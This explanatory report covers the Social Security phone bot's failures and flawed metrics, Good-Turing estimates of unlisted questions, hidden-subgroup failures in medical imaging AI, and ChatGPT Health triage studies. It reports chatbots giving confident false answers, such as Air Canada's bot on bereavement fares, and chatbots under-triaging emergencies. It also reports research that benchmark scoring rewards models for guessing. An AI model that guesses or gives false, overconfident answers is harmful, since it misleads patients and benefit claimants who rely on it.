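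*How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, an article from AARP, the American organisation for older people, dates the bot to April 2025. Anyone who rings Social Security's national 800 number now hears an automated voice ask, "How can I help you today?" AARP describes the bot as generative AI, which would mean that it composes its own sentences. But Stephen McGraw, an agency spokesman quoted in Government Executive's *Senate Democrats want more information on SSA's use of AI*, said that the software only matches a caller's words with frequently asked questions and does not generate the reply. Callers' complaints about canned answers fit McGraw's version better. If he is right, the bot is more like AT&T's call router of the 1990s than a modern voice agent, except that it sends callers to a stored answer instead of a department.

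### John McGing's call

John McGing, a former SSA employee in Maryland, called on his son's behalf to ask how to prevent overpayments, which are benefits the agency pays by mistake and may later recover. According to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, the bot answered whatever he said with stock replies to general questions, and pressing keys had no effect. He reached an employee only when the bot, as he put it, "glitched or whatever".

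This kind of matching software typically compares the caller's words with every stored question and gives each question a score. One question always scores highest, even when none is a good match. Like AT&T's router, such a system needs a minimum score, below which it passes the call to a person. If the minimum is too low, a caller who keeps rewording an unlisted question keeps getting irrelevant replies, as McGing did.

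A longer list might have helped McGing, but it cannot help every caller. Kristen Dama, a lawyer at Community Legal Services of Philadelphia, told AARP about a client who called to ask whether the agency had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment. The bot replied with information about a railroad retirement programme and domestic partnerships. The answer was in the client's case file, so no stored text could contain it, however common the question.

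The bot also failed on ordinary questions. AARP called it about 25 times, in a test it acknowledges was not scientific. On some calls the bot could not answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. On others it confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a separate programme for people with low incomes who are old or disabled. When asked how to estimate a benefit, it recommended the agency's website in general terms, and mentioned the online estimate only after the caller repeated the question word for word. Some of the early complaints were therefore about an unfinished product and had little to do with rare questions. Dama said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch, although it still disconnected some of her clients once it classed their question as answered.

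### What former officials, the agency and advocates say

Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under President Biden, told KFF Health News that her team had been developing a phone bot too, but had wanted to organize the rules and policy texts it drew on first, so its answers would be accurate and consistent. In her view, the new leadership decided to "go fast and fix it later". Kathleen Romig, a former SSA official now at the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, had heard from a former executive that the agency used its standard questions and answers without adapting them to individual situations. Romig's account is second-hand, and Escobar-Alava was defending her own decision to wait, but what they describe would produce the kind of replies McGing got.

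The agency did not answer KFF's questions. Its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, wrote to Senator Elizabeth Warren that it was becoming a "digital-first agency" and that automation eased the burden on its local offices. Warren and three other senators had complained in June 2025 that the bot answered questions callers had not asked and cut people off too early. McGraw replied that the agency analysed the bot's performance every day, and that background noise or a poor connection could affect it.

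*In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse* (Savin, Freitag and Borus, March 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from people with unusual questions. Between July and September 2025, the researchers interviewed 52 lawyers, paralegals and benefits specialists at 32 organisations that help people claim disability benefits. The respondents feared retaliation from the agency, so the researchers gave them pseudonyms.

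Jane, a paralegal, said that her local offices had replaced a key-press menu with an AI assistant that was "far less navigable". Tina, a lawyer, found that callers who could not give the bot the right words could not reach staff. After a few weeks, many respondents had learned which keyword to repeat until the bot transferred them to a person, and one of them, Colin, called the system manageable for that reason. Someone who calls the agency once a year doesn't get that practice. Elaine, a benefits specialist, had a client with a speech disability who came to her office for help getting past the bot because it could not understand the client.

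Reaching an employee often didn't resolve the caller's question. Staff on the national line told Nadine, a lawyer, to take questions about individual cases to the local office. The local lines had the bot too, and they often rerouted calls to other offices, whose staff could see only part of the file. She described it as "getting stuck in a loop". Phone records could show that somebody had answered each of those calls.

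The study cannot show how often the bot fails. The researchers recruited mainly through advocates' mailing lists, and more than half of the interviews came from the Chicago and Philadelphia regions. The agency was also losing staff and changing its rules at the same time, so the interviews cannot isolate the bot's effect. The researchers wrote in Fortune (2026) that disability benefits had been hard to get even before 2025. An SSA spokesperson called the research "biased", according to Inquisitr's *Social Security Wait Times Have Doubled* (2026). The respondents are not typical callers, but they are useful here because they handle difficult cases for a living, and a survey of ordinary callers would include few such cases.

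### The Inspector General's audit

In June 2025 the agency removed phone waiting times and other measures from its website. Warren asked for an audit, and the SSA Office of the Inspector General published the results in *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). The auditors recalculated the monthly figures from the phone system's data and concluded that the published metrics were accurate and that service had improved. The 800 number received about 94 million calls in the fiscal year ending in September 2025. Automation handled 37% of them, employees handled 35%, callers abandoned 25%, and 3% got a busy signal.

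The agency announced the audit under the headline *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025). Social Security Works, a campaign group, doubted the auditors' independence because President Trump had fired the agency's inspector general. It also accused them of burying the most important finding, that about 25 million calls had ended without service. That number is in the audit's opening summary, so "burying" is unfair, but the agency's headline doesn't mention it.

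The most striking increase was in automated calls, from an average of about 300,000 a month in the previous fiscal year to almost 2.9 million. The auditors list the bot among the features behind the rise, but its share is uncertain. If AARP's date is right, the bot arrived halfway through the fiscal year. Automation also includes older services, such as ordering a replacement Medicare card. Until April 2025, the agency counted each automated response as a call, so a caller who used two services counted twice. The auditors did not check the previous year's figures, which came from a different phone system. In September 2025, after the agency had corrected its counting method, automation handled 1.6 million calls, according to AARP.

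The agency's main measure of waiting is the average speed of answer, the time that callers actively spend on hold before they speak to an employee. If the expected wait is more than five minutes, the system offers a callback. When a caller accepts the initial offer, the agency counts the wait as zero, however long the callback takes. The auditors also obtained separate averages for callers who stayed on hold and callers who waited for a callback:

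| | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 13 min | 30 min | 7 min |
| Average wait for callers who stayed on hold | 51 min | 100 min | 19 min |
| Average wait for a callback | 109 min | 152 min | 62 min |

Suppose four people call, and one holds for 60 minutes while the other three accept callbacks that come after 110 minutes. The average speed of answer counts the callbacks as zero minutes, so it is 60 / 4 = 15 minutes, but the callers waited an average of 97.5 minutes to speak to an employee. These numbers are close to the real ones. AARP reports that about three-quarters of callers waited for a callback, and the official average for the year was 15 minutes.

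All three measures were much better in September than in January, but the bot may have contributed little to the improvement. The average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June 2025 to 7.5 in July, when about 1,000 employees from local offices began to help on the 800 number.

### How accurate figures miss unusual questions

The agency calculates those waiting times without regard to what the caller asked. It starts measuring when a caller chooses to speak to an employee, so the time McGing spent with the bot before that would not count. A seven-minute wait affects the average the same way whether or not the employee who answers solves the problem.

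A call counts as handled by automation if the system served the caller without sending the call to an employee. The auditors found that 3.8 million callers abandoned the automated system between May and September 2025, which they describe as hanging up without giving a response or completing a task. A caller who asks about an overpayment, hears about railroad pensions and hangs up has given a response, so the call may well count as handled, much as a failed call to Emma was recorded as answered in a surgery's figures.

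The 25 million calls without service are harder to interpret than they look. The auditors' description covers several events:

- callers hung up while they were in the queue
- callers did not pick up any of three attempts to ring them back
- staff had not returned a callback by the end of the day, so the agency cancelled it
- every queue was full, and the caller got a busy message

Most of this is a matter of capacity, so the figure is good evidence that the line was overloaded but provides little evidence about the bot. Callers with common questions and callers with unusual ones can both give up after half an hour, and the records will look the same. The figure also counts calls rather than people. Someone who gave up five times adds five to it, so nobody can convert it into the share of the public that went without help.

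The agency also surveyed callers after their calls, and an average of 87% of respondents said it had resolved their issue on first contact. But only callers who had spoken to an employee could take the survey, so the 87% left out those who hung up after the bot gave them an irrelevant answer. Callers who dealt only with automation could comment only through a website form, which collected opinions on all the agency's services together.

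By contrast, *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026), a survey of advocates and representatives, found that nearly half said they rarely or never resolved a client's issue with a single contact. Both surveys could be accurate, since many people turn to an advocate only after failing to resolve the issue themselves.

The agency already has better evidence in its call transcripts. It told the auditors that it routinely reviews transcripts of calls with both employees and automation. It could use them to count how often callers respond to an answer by repeating their question or immediately asking for an agent. It could also link calls from the same number to see how many people called back that day.

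Reported waits continued to fall. Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) summarises the agency's October 2026 claims that its average speed of answer for the fiscal year was 5.6 minutes and that call routing and voice recognition together handled 40% of calls. Neither number measures whether the answers were right. In June, Romig had told The Daily Upside, for *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?*, that she hoped she was wrong, but that such a dramatic improvement after deep staff cuts "strains credulity". Foster's *Social Security had about 25 million abandoned calls* reports that the inspector general's annual review repeated the figure of 25 million abandoned calls in November, but this was still the count for the previous fiscal year.

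There is little sign that the agency has moved to a more capable bot. It asked the public for ideas on a new AI strategy, with responses due on 28 September 2026. According to FedScoop's *SSA seeks direction for new enterprise AI strategy*, the agency's inventory of AI uses listed only one agentic system (one that can carry out tasks by itself), an internal programming tool not yet in use.

### Estimating what a list leaves out

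The agency could also estimate how many calls concern questions that nobody has asked before. The method comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who developed it during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. Staff sort a sample of N calls by kind and count the kinds that occur exactly once, N₁. The Good-Turing estimate is then

P(next call is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

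If 10,000 calls include 600 kinds that occur only once, the chance that the next call is of a new kind is about 600 / 10,000, or 6%.

This works because the next call to come in is in almost the same position as each call already in the sample. Exactly 600 of the 10,000 sampled calls were the only one of their kind, so 6% would have been new to somebody who had seen the other 9,999. The chance that the next call will be new is therefore also about 6%.

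Let pₖ be the share of all calls that are of kind k. The chance that call N is the first of kind k is pₖ(1 − pₖ)^(N−1). Summing this over all kinds gives the chance that call N is of a new kind. The expected number of kinds that occur exactly once in N calls is N times that sum. Dividing the observed number of such kinds by N therefore gives the correct chance on average, even if the total number of kinds is unknown.

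The estimate is a lower limit on the share of calls a short list misses, because the list also omits some questions that callers in the sample asked. If the 74 most common kinds of question account for 8,000 of the 10,000 calls, about 20% of future calls will involve questions that aren't on the list. If the agency wrote an answer for every kind in the sample, that share would fall to about 6%, and the agency would need new recordings to reduce it further. On a line with 94 million calls a year, 6% is about 5.6 million calls.

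The result depends on how people sort the calls. McGing's question is familiar if all overpayment calls count as one kind, but it may be the only example in the sample if preventing an overpayment is counted separately from repaying one. For a list of stored answers, a sensible rule is to group two calls only if the same reply would satisfy both. Staff also have to work from what callers said rather than the bot's record of matches, which assigns questions to the same 74 entries and so can never contain a new kind.

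The method assumes that calls are independent, but some people call back about the same problem. If one person calls five times about a rare problem that nobody else raises, that problem is counted five times instead of once and drops out of N₁. A phone line that fails people with unusual questions makes them call again, which lowers the estimate of how many unusual questions there are. Counting only each person's first call about each problem would correct most of this error.

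The other assumption is that future calls come from the same mix as the sample, but a change in the law can alter that mix overnight. The agency blamed a surge in calls in early 2025 on the Social Security Fairness Act, which affected over 3.2 million beneficiaries. Suppose a sample from before such a law gave an estimate of 6% for the chance that a call is of a new kind. Afterwards, 15% of calls concern the law, and 80% of those are of kinds missing from the sample. The true chance is then 0.85 × 6% + 0.15 × 80%, or about 17%. The agency could use only recent calls, but a smaller sample gives a less precise estimate.

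Some changes make a stored answer wrong without changing the questions callers ask. Savin and colleagues describe how the agency changed the share of a benefit that it automatically withholds to recover an overpayment. In March 2025 it raised the rate from 10% to 100% for new overpayments of retirement, survivors' and disability insurance benefits, and at the end of April it cut the rate to 50%. Callers could have asked the same question throughout, so a Good-Turing estimate would not have changed, but an answer stored in February would have been wrong by the end of March.

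### Irrelevant answers and false ones

A generative system can reply to a question that nobody foresaw, so it might have helped McGing, but it might also have told him something untrue. Dama's client could tell at once that railroad pensions had nothing to do with the question, so they knew to try again. A caller has no such warning when a false answer fits the question.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought tickets at the ordinary price, and the airline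 later refused to refund the difference. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, though people often cite the case as an example of a language model making up an answer. The conversation took place shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so the false answer may have been a stored one. The ruling does not bind other courts. The case is better evidence that a plausible mistake can cause harm than of how often generative systems make such mistakes.

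A fixed list of replies can mislead in the same way if the bot gives a correct answer about the wrong programme. The withholding rate for SSI stayed at 10% while the rate for other benefits rose to 100%, and AARP found the bot confusing SSI with retirement benefits. But an agency's experts can read all 74 replies before launch and again whenever a rule changes, which they could not do for everything a generative system might produce.

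Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain some of those false answers with the same reasoning as the Good-Turing estimate. A model can't work out a fact with no pattern behind it, such as a little-known person's birthday, if the fact wasn't in its training text. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how much of the total is missing from it, just as one-off calls indicate how many kinds of question are missing from a sample. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, they predict that the model will give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. These errors come mainly from the missing facts, and the model may answer correctly about many of the facts that appear once.

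In simplified form, their result is

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − δ − (a term that shrinks as the training text grows)

Here s is the share of facts seen exactly once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so 2/m is only about half a percentage point.

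The result applies to a base model, which has been trained to imitate text but not to be a useful assistant. It also assumes that questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text and that the model is reasonably well calibrated. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no false statements, but it would imitate the text poorly and δ would be large.

Most questions to the SSA are quite different from questions about birthdays. The agency's rules are connected and appear in many documents, so a model may be able to infer an answer it never saw. A developer can also have the system look up the current regulation before it replies. For both reasons, the formula is a poor way to predict a benefits bot's error rate. Looking things up helps less when the search finds no relevant rule or finds an outdated one, and the model still has to choose between guessing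 and declining to answer.

Kalai and colleagues think that later training often fails to discourage guessing because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 50% chance of being right, guessing earns it half a point on average. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and deducting points for wrong answers. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so the same guess now loses one point on average (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3) and declining scores better. This works only if the model's confidence estimates are accurate, and users may not put up with an assistant that often declines. Frequent declining is less of a problem on a phone line, where the system can transfer the caller to a person when it has no answer.

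The paper also argues that false answers are avoidable. A system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never invent anything. The SSA's bot had a fixed set of answers, but it kept answering when McGing asked about something outside that set.

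## Medical AI tools that miss the less typical patient

The Good-Turing estimate works only after staff have sorted calls into kinds, and sometimes nobody knows that one kind should be two. This is common in collections of medical images, where a label such as "lung cancer" covers several tumours that look different on a scan. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called the problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A model can do badly on a subgroup that nobody has recognised in the data, even when its overall score is excellent.

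### A model that recognised the treatment

Their most serious example was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which happens when air leaks into the space around a lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. The researchers used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients to test an existing model for detecting collapsed lungs and other conditions. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain.

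A model like this learns from images labeled "pneumothorax" (collapsed lung), and it can use anything in the picture that helps predict the label. The edge of a collapsed lung may be only a faint line, while a chest drain is easy to see. In the test images, 80% of collapsed lungs had a drain, so a model that learned to find drains would be right about most of them without finding the faint line. The drain is there because a doctor has already made the diagnosis, but the label doesn't include that information.

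The researchers scored the model by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it rates a random image with the condition above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. When it reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% of the time in the group without. Part of the gap between 90% and 60% arises because collapsed lungs were rarer in the group without drains, which means fewer correct alarms for the same number of false ones.

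A collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. The model did best on patients whose doctors had already found the problem, so a hospital that bought it because of its overall score would have learned little about how well the model detected untreated cases, where the hospital most needed help.

The drain may not explain the whole gap. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought the labels were also more reliable for images with drains, and lung collapses that need a drain may be larger and easier to see. A more direct test would be to erase the drains from the images and run the model again.

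In two other collections, models did worse on some subgroups for different reasons. A model for hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of fractures, but only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of cervical fractures, a less common type. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the weakest subgroup was degenerative joint disease, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.91 overall, even though it was the most common abnormality the radiologist labelled. Its labels were poor, since the collection marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal. The researchers doubted that this weakness would harm anyone, because degenerative disease is seldom urgent.

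### Average and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is the sum of each subgroup's share of the cases multiplied by its accuracy:

average accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Here wₖ is the share of subgroup k and aₖ is the model's accuracy on it. Suppose a hypothetical model detects 95% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 60% of those without. If 80% have a drain, it detects 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88% overall. In an emergency department where only 10% have a drain, the same model detects 63.5%.

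Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the subgroup where the system does worst, which here is 60%. It is the same in both hospitals because it doesn't depend on each subgroup's share of patients. It also doesn't measure how harmful the errors are, so the subgroup with the lowest accuracy may not be the one where errors do the most harm.

Measuring it takes more data than people tend to expect. A subgroup that makes up 2% of 1,000 test cases has 20 cases. If the model gets 16 of them right, its observed accuracy is 80%, but luck plays a large part in so small a sample. At the usual 95% level, the result is compatible with any true accuracy p that satisfies

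|0.80 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 20)

which gives a range of roughly 58% to 92%. The model could be failing two patients in five or one in twelve. If it got 950 of the 1,000 cases right overall, the range for its average accuracy would be only about 93.5% to 96.2%. A team can therefore know the average precisely and know almost nothing about the subgroup.

To estimate the subgroup's accuracy to within five points, the team would need about 246 of its cases, which would take a random test set of about 12,300. Collecting the rare cases on purpose takes much less work, but somebody has to know which ones to look for. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to mark out such subsets within their test data, and describes evidence on subsets as an important requirement for approval by the FDA, the US medical regulator.

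### Training a model to do better on a weak subgroup

The most direct remedy is to add more examples of the weak subgroup to the training data. If no more are available, a developer can reweight the existing ones. When 20% of the collapsed lungs have no drain, counting each of those images four times gives both groups equal influence. This doesn't add any information, though, so if the subgroup has only twenty patients, the model still has only those twenty to learn from.

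Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights as training goes along. Ordinary training reduces the average loss, where loss is a penalty for how far the model's answers are from the right ones. Group DRO tries to reduce the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over models: the largest of L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ

where Lₖ is the average loss on group k. In practice, the procedure is as follows:

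1. The developer records which group each training image belongs to and gives the groups equal weights.
2. The program runs the model on a batch of images and works out the average loss for each group.
3. It multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small number that sets the speed, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. It adjusts the model to reduce the weighted total of the losses, then returns to step 2 with new images.

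For example, the loss might be 0.2 on images with drains and 1.2 on images without, with η set to 0.5. Each group starts with a weight of 50%. The weight on images without drains rises to 62% after one round and, if the losses stay the same, to 73% after two. Finding drains no longer helps the model much, because most of the penalty now comes from images that have none. As the model's loss on those images falls, the weights change more slowly.

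The method can backfire. If a group's loss is high because its labels are wrong, the program keeps adding weight to the errors. Accuracy on the larger group may also fall. A large network can fit every training image almost perfectly, which brings all the losses close to zero, so they no longer show which group needs more weight. Developers therefore have to stop the training early or restrict the model in some other way.

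The first step is a bigger obstacle, because a developer who has never thought about chest drains will not have recorded which patients had one. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that group-robust methods typically assume this information is available, and that hospital records may not include the feature that matters. Some methods need fewer labels, including JTT, which trains a model, collects the examples it got wrong and gives them extra weight in a second round of training. That would probably pick up many untreated lungs, along with any mislabelled images.

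### Looking for subgroups that nobody has named

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find a hidden subgroup. Experts can write a fuller list of labels in advance, but they will miss any subgroup they don't think of. An auditor can study the model's errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, but may overlook a dangerous pattern that appears only a few times. Software can also search for subgroups automatically.

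For the automatic search, the researchers used k-means clustering, which grouped images by how similar their representations were in the model's internal layers. They ran it with two to five groups and looked for a pair with very different error rates. It worked well on the collapsed lungs, where 84% of the images in the low-error group had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error group. It failed on the bone and joint X-rays. Metal hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error group and 26% of the low-error group, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%, so the two groups were too similar for a reviewer to tell what distinguished the hard cases.

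*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason searches like this can fail. Training teaches a network to ignore differences irrelevant to the label, such as how the machine took the picture. If those differences then cause errors, the network's internal layers may hold too little information about the differences for clustering to find them. Software that flags unusual images also has trouble, because a slight change in how a hospital takes X-rays can reduce accuracy without making any image look strange.

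A search for weak subgroups can also flag some that look weak only by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 50 subgroups, and each is tested on 20 cases, the lowest score will be 60% or less about four times in five. A developer who picks out the worst of many subgroups needs to check the result on new cases from that subgroup before changing the model.

### Learning from a single example

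Some subgroups are so rare that the training data contain only one example. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that a model may have to memorise such examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. By his definition, a model memorises the label of an example if it gives that label when the example is in its training data but would be unlikely to give it otherwise. The amount of memorisation is the difference between two probabilities:

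P(correct label after training with the example) − P(correct label after training without it)

If the probabilities are 95% and 10%, the model has learned almost everything it knows about that image from the image itself.

Feldman argues that fitting a model to isolated data points can make it more accurate when the data has a long tail, though most statistics courses warn against doing so. When a training set contains only one image of an odd kind, the learner can't tell whether it is a one-off or belongs to a rare kind that will come up again. If enough of these images belong to real kinds, a model that ignores them all will get many future cases wrong.

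By an extension of the Good-Turing estimate, the share of future cases that belong to kinds seen exactly once in training is about 2N₂ / N, where N₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice and N is the number of training examples. If 10,000 training images include 250 kinds seen exactly twice, that share is about 500 / 10,000, or 5%. A model that learned nothing from single examples could lose up to five percentage points of accuracy, though it would still get some of those cases right from features they share with common ones.

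It is less certain how far this applies to real medical data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear whether the theoretical settings generalise to more typical datasets, and that memorising is harmful when many labels are wrong. According to *SoK* (2023), another survey, a model will probably memorise both useful rare examples and mislabelled ones, and the two cannot be told apart by how strongly the model has memorised them. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can combine features memorised from rare examples to handle combinations it has never seen.

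Memorisation also conflicts with privacy. A hospital may want a guarantee that its model does not depend on any one patient's record. If Feldman is right, that guarantee reduces accuracy most for patients with rare conditions, since the model may have only one record of such a condition to learn from.

### ChatGPT Health and the two emergencies

Researchers can find a subgroup by looking at errors, as with the untreated lungs, or choose subgroups before they test, as in the best-known study of a medical chatbot for the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbot's triage, meaning its advice on how urgently a person needs care. Testing began two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026.

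The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as blood results. They then made 16 variants of each version, for a total of 960 prompts, by changing the patient's race and sex, adding or removing an obstacle to care such as poor insurance, and adding or removing a misleading comment from a friend or relative. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency and could not ask questions.

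For the reference standard, three physicians independently assigned levels using clinical guidelines. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Half of the vignettes had one correct level, and in the other half two neighbouring levels were acceptable. The results for the vignettes with one correct level were:

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
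|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |
| All | 480 | 66.2% | 9.0% | 24.8% |

The chatbot was least accurate for people who could have stayed at home. Most of these errors meant an unnecessary appointment, and it sent none of these patients to an emergency department. It was more accurate on emergencies, but errors there matter far more, and emergencies are probably too rare in real use to affect the average much.

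All 64 responses to emergencies came from two scenarios. In one, a 36-year-old with asthma had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using his inhaler four times. In 28 of 32 responses, ChatGPT Health under-triaged this case, meaning its advice was not urgent enough. The version with test results included a slightly raised level of carbon dioxide in the blood. Someone who is breathing hard should have a low level, so a raised one is a sign that the patient is tiring. The chatbot mentioned the result but treated it as reassuring that he was "still speaking in full sentences".

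The other scenario was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. The chatbot missed 5 of 32, all in the version with blood results, where it described some of the other readings as reassuring. Adding test results raised accuracy across all the single-answer vignettes from 54.6% to 77.9%, but accuracy on emergencies fell from 53.1% to 43.8%. That drop is three responses out of 32 and may be due to chance.

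The researchers also tested ChatGPT Health on four classic emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. It sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. It recognised conditions with obvious signs but did worse when the danger depended on how an illness was likely to develop.

Its suicide-crisis banner was also erratic, appearing for only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For a man who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only his symptoms and in none when the prompt included normal blood results.

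Misleading comments raised the share of shifted answers from 3.3% to 13.3% in the cases with two acceptable levels, though nearly all of the shifted answers were still acceptable. The study found no significant difference by race, but this is weak reassurance because there were so few errors to compare. The under-triage rate for Black patients could have been anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower than for white patients to 14 points higher.

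### How much the 51.6% can bear

The emergency figure drew most of the attention because of its size, but it rests on little evidence. Treating the 64 responses as separate tests gives a range of about 40% to 63%, but they aren't separate, because the 16 variants of a vignette differ only in details that mostly left the answer unchanged. A reviewer in the published review file of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* made the same objection to the 960 prompts as a whole, and noted that asthma accounted for most of the missed emergencies. Including the four classic emergencies would lower the rate from 33 in 64 (52%) to 33 in 192 (17%). Neither rate applies to emergencies in general, since the researchers chose which ones to include.

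Another reviewer thought the errors at both extremes probably occurred because such cases are rare in the training data. That fits the long-tail explanation, but the study did not examine the training data, and classic emergencies, which are also at an extreme, did not produce these errors. Medical texts describe strokes at length, so a condition that is rare among patients can still be common in a model's training data.

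OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". In a fuller reply in Medical Economics, the company said that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, that only a limited number of people had access, and that it was still working on safety before a wider release. The researchers had argued that the product was unlikely to perform better in real use, because users would give it worse information than a tidy vignette does. Either side could be right, since patients leave things out but can also answer follow-up questions.

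Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, looked at how much the format mattered. They ran the 60 original vignettes, without the variations, on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used either the original wording or a rewrite in a patient's voice, and let the models answer with a letter or in their own words:

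| Wording and answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, own words | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice, own words | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's voice, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy changed by less than six points, while the emergency figure tripled. The models' free-text answers were often better than their scores. All the supposed misses advised seeing a doctor the same day, usually with instructions to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The two language models that graded the answers rated this advice as "24–48 hours" because the scale had no level between that and "now".

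This supports OpenAI's complaint that a single forced answer is a poor measure of a conversation. It doesn't show that free conversation would have produced better advice, since no patient ever replied to the models' questions. An earlier experiment by the same team, on 17 scenarios of its own, had suggested the opposite. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the emergency department for an asthma patient in none of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues concluded that the format can create or remove failures, and proposed a test with several turns and scripted patient replies.

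One comparison counts against ChatGPT Health regardless of format. On the asthma case with test results, the six other models chose the emergency department in all 12 attempts with the original prompt. ChatGPT Health, which ran on the small model gpt-5-mini, had under-triaged the same case in 13 of 16 attempts. The asthma case without test results is harder to judge. All six models often rated it below an emergency in every format, and a doctor who audited the answers disagreed with the three physicians' view that it had to be rated an emergency.

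### Newer models and human clinicians

Later tests still find serious misses, though at lower rates. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all cases and 8% of high-risk ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 16% of the high-risk cases and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 22%. The high-risk rates are based on only 50 responses per model, so even the best result, 4 out of 50, is compatible with a true rate of 3% to 19%. The questions also differ from those in the ChatGPT Health test, so the lower rates are not a reliable measure of progress.

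Other tools err in the opposite direction. Jia and colleagues (2026) compared a system for physicians with the ChatGPT Health result in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*. However, replacing a language model with firmer rules does not guarantee safety. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compared two versions of a patient-facing tool and found that the one in which a language model judged urgency under-triaged less than the one that used a statistical model and structured questions. The study also found that language models agreed poorly with clinicians when grading the tools' answers, which is a reason for caution about any result that depends on automatic grading.

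In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots' confidence ratings were too poorly calibrated to signal when a patient should be referred to a person. The chatbots rated their own confidence as high in 95.6% of 1,665 answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency.

None of this shows how well a nurse or doctor would have done. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, thinks that human clinicians are still better than AI at real-world triage. This is plausible because they can ask questions and often see or hear the patient. But physicians in the ChatGPT Health study set the correct answers and did not take the test themselves. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked their auditing doctor to choose the right level of urgency for 15 contested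 answers, only six of the doctor's choices fell within the benchmark's accepted range.

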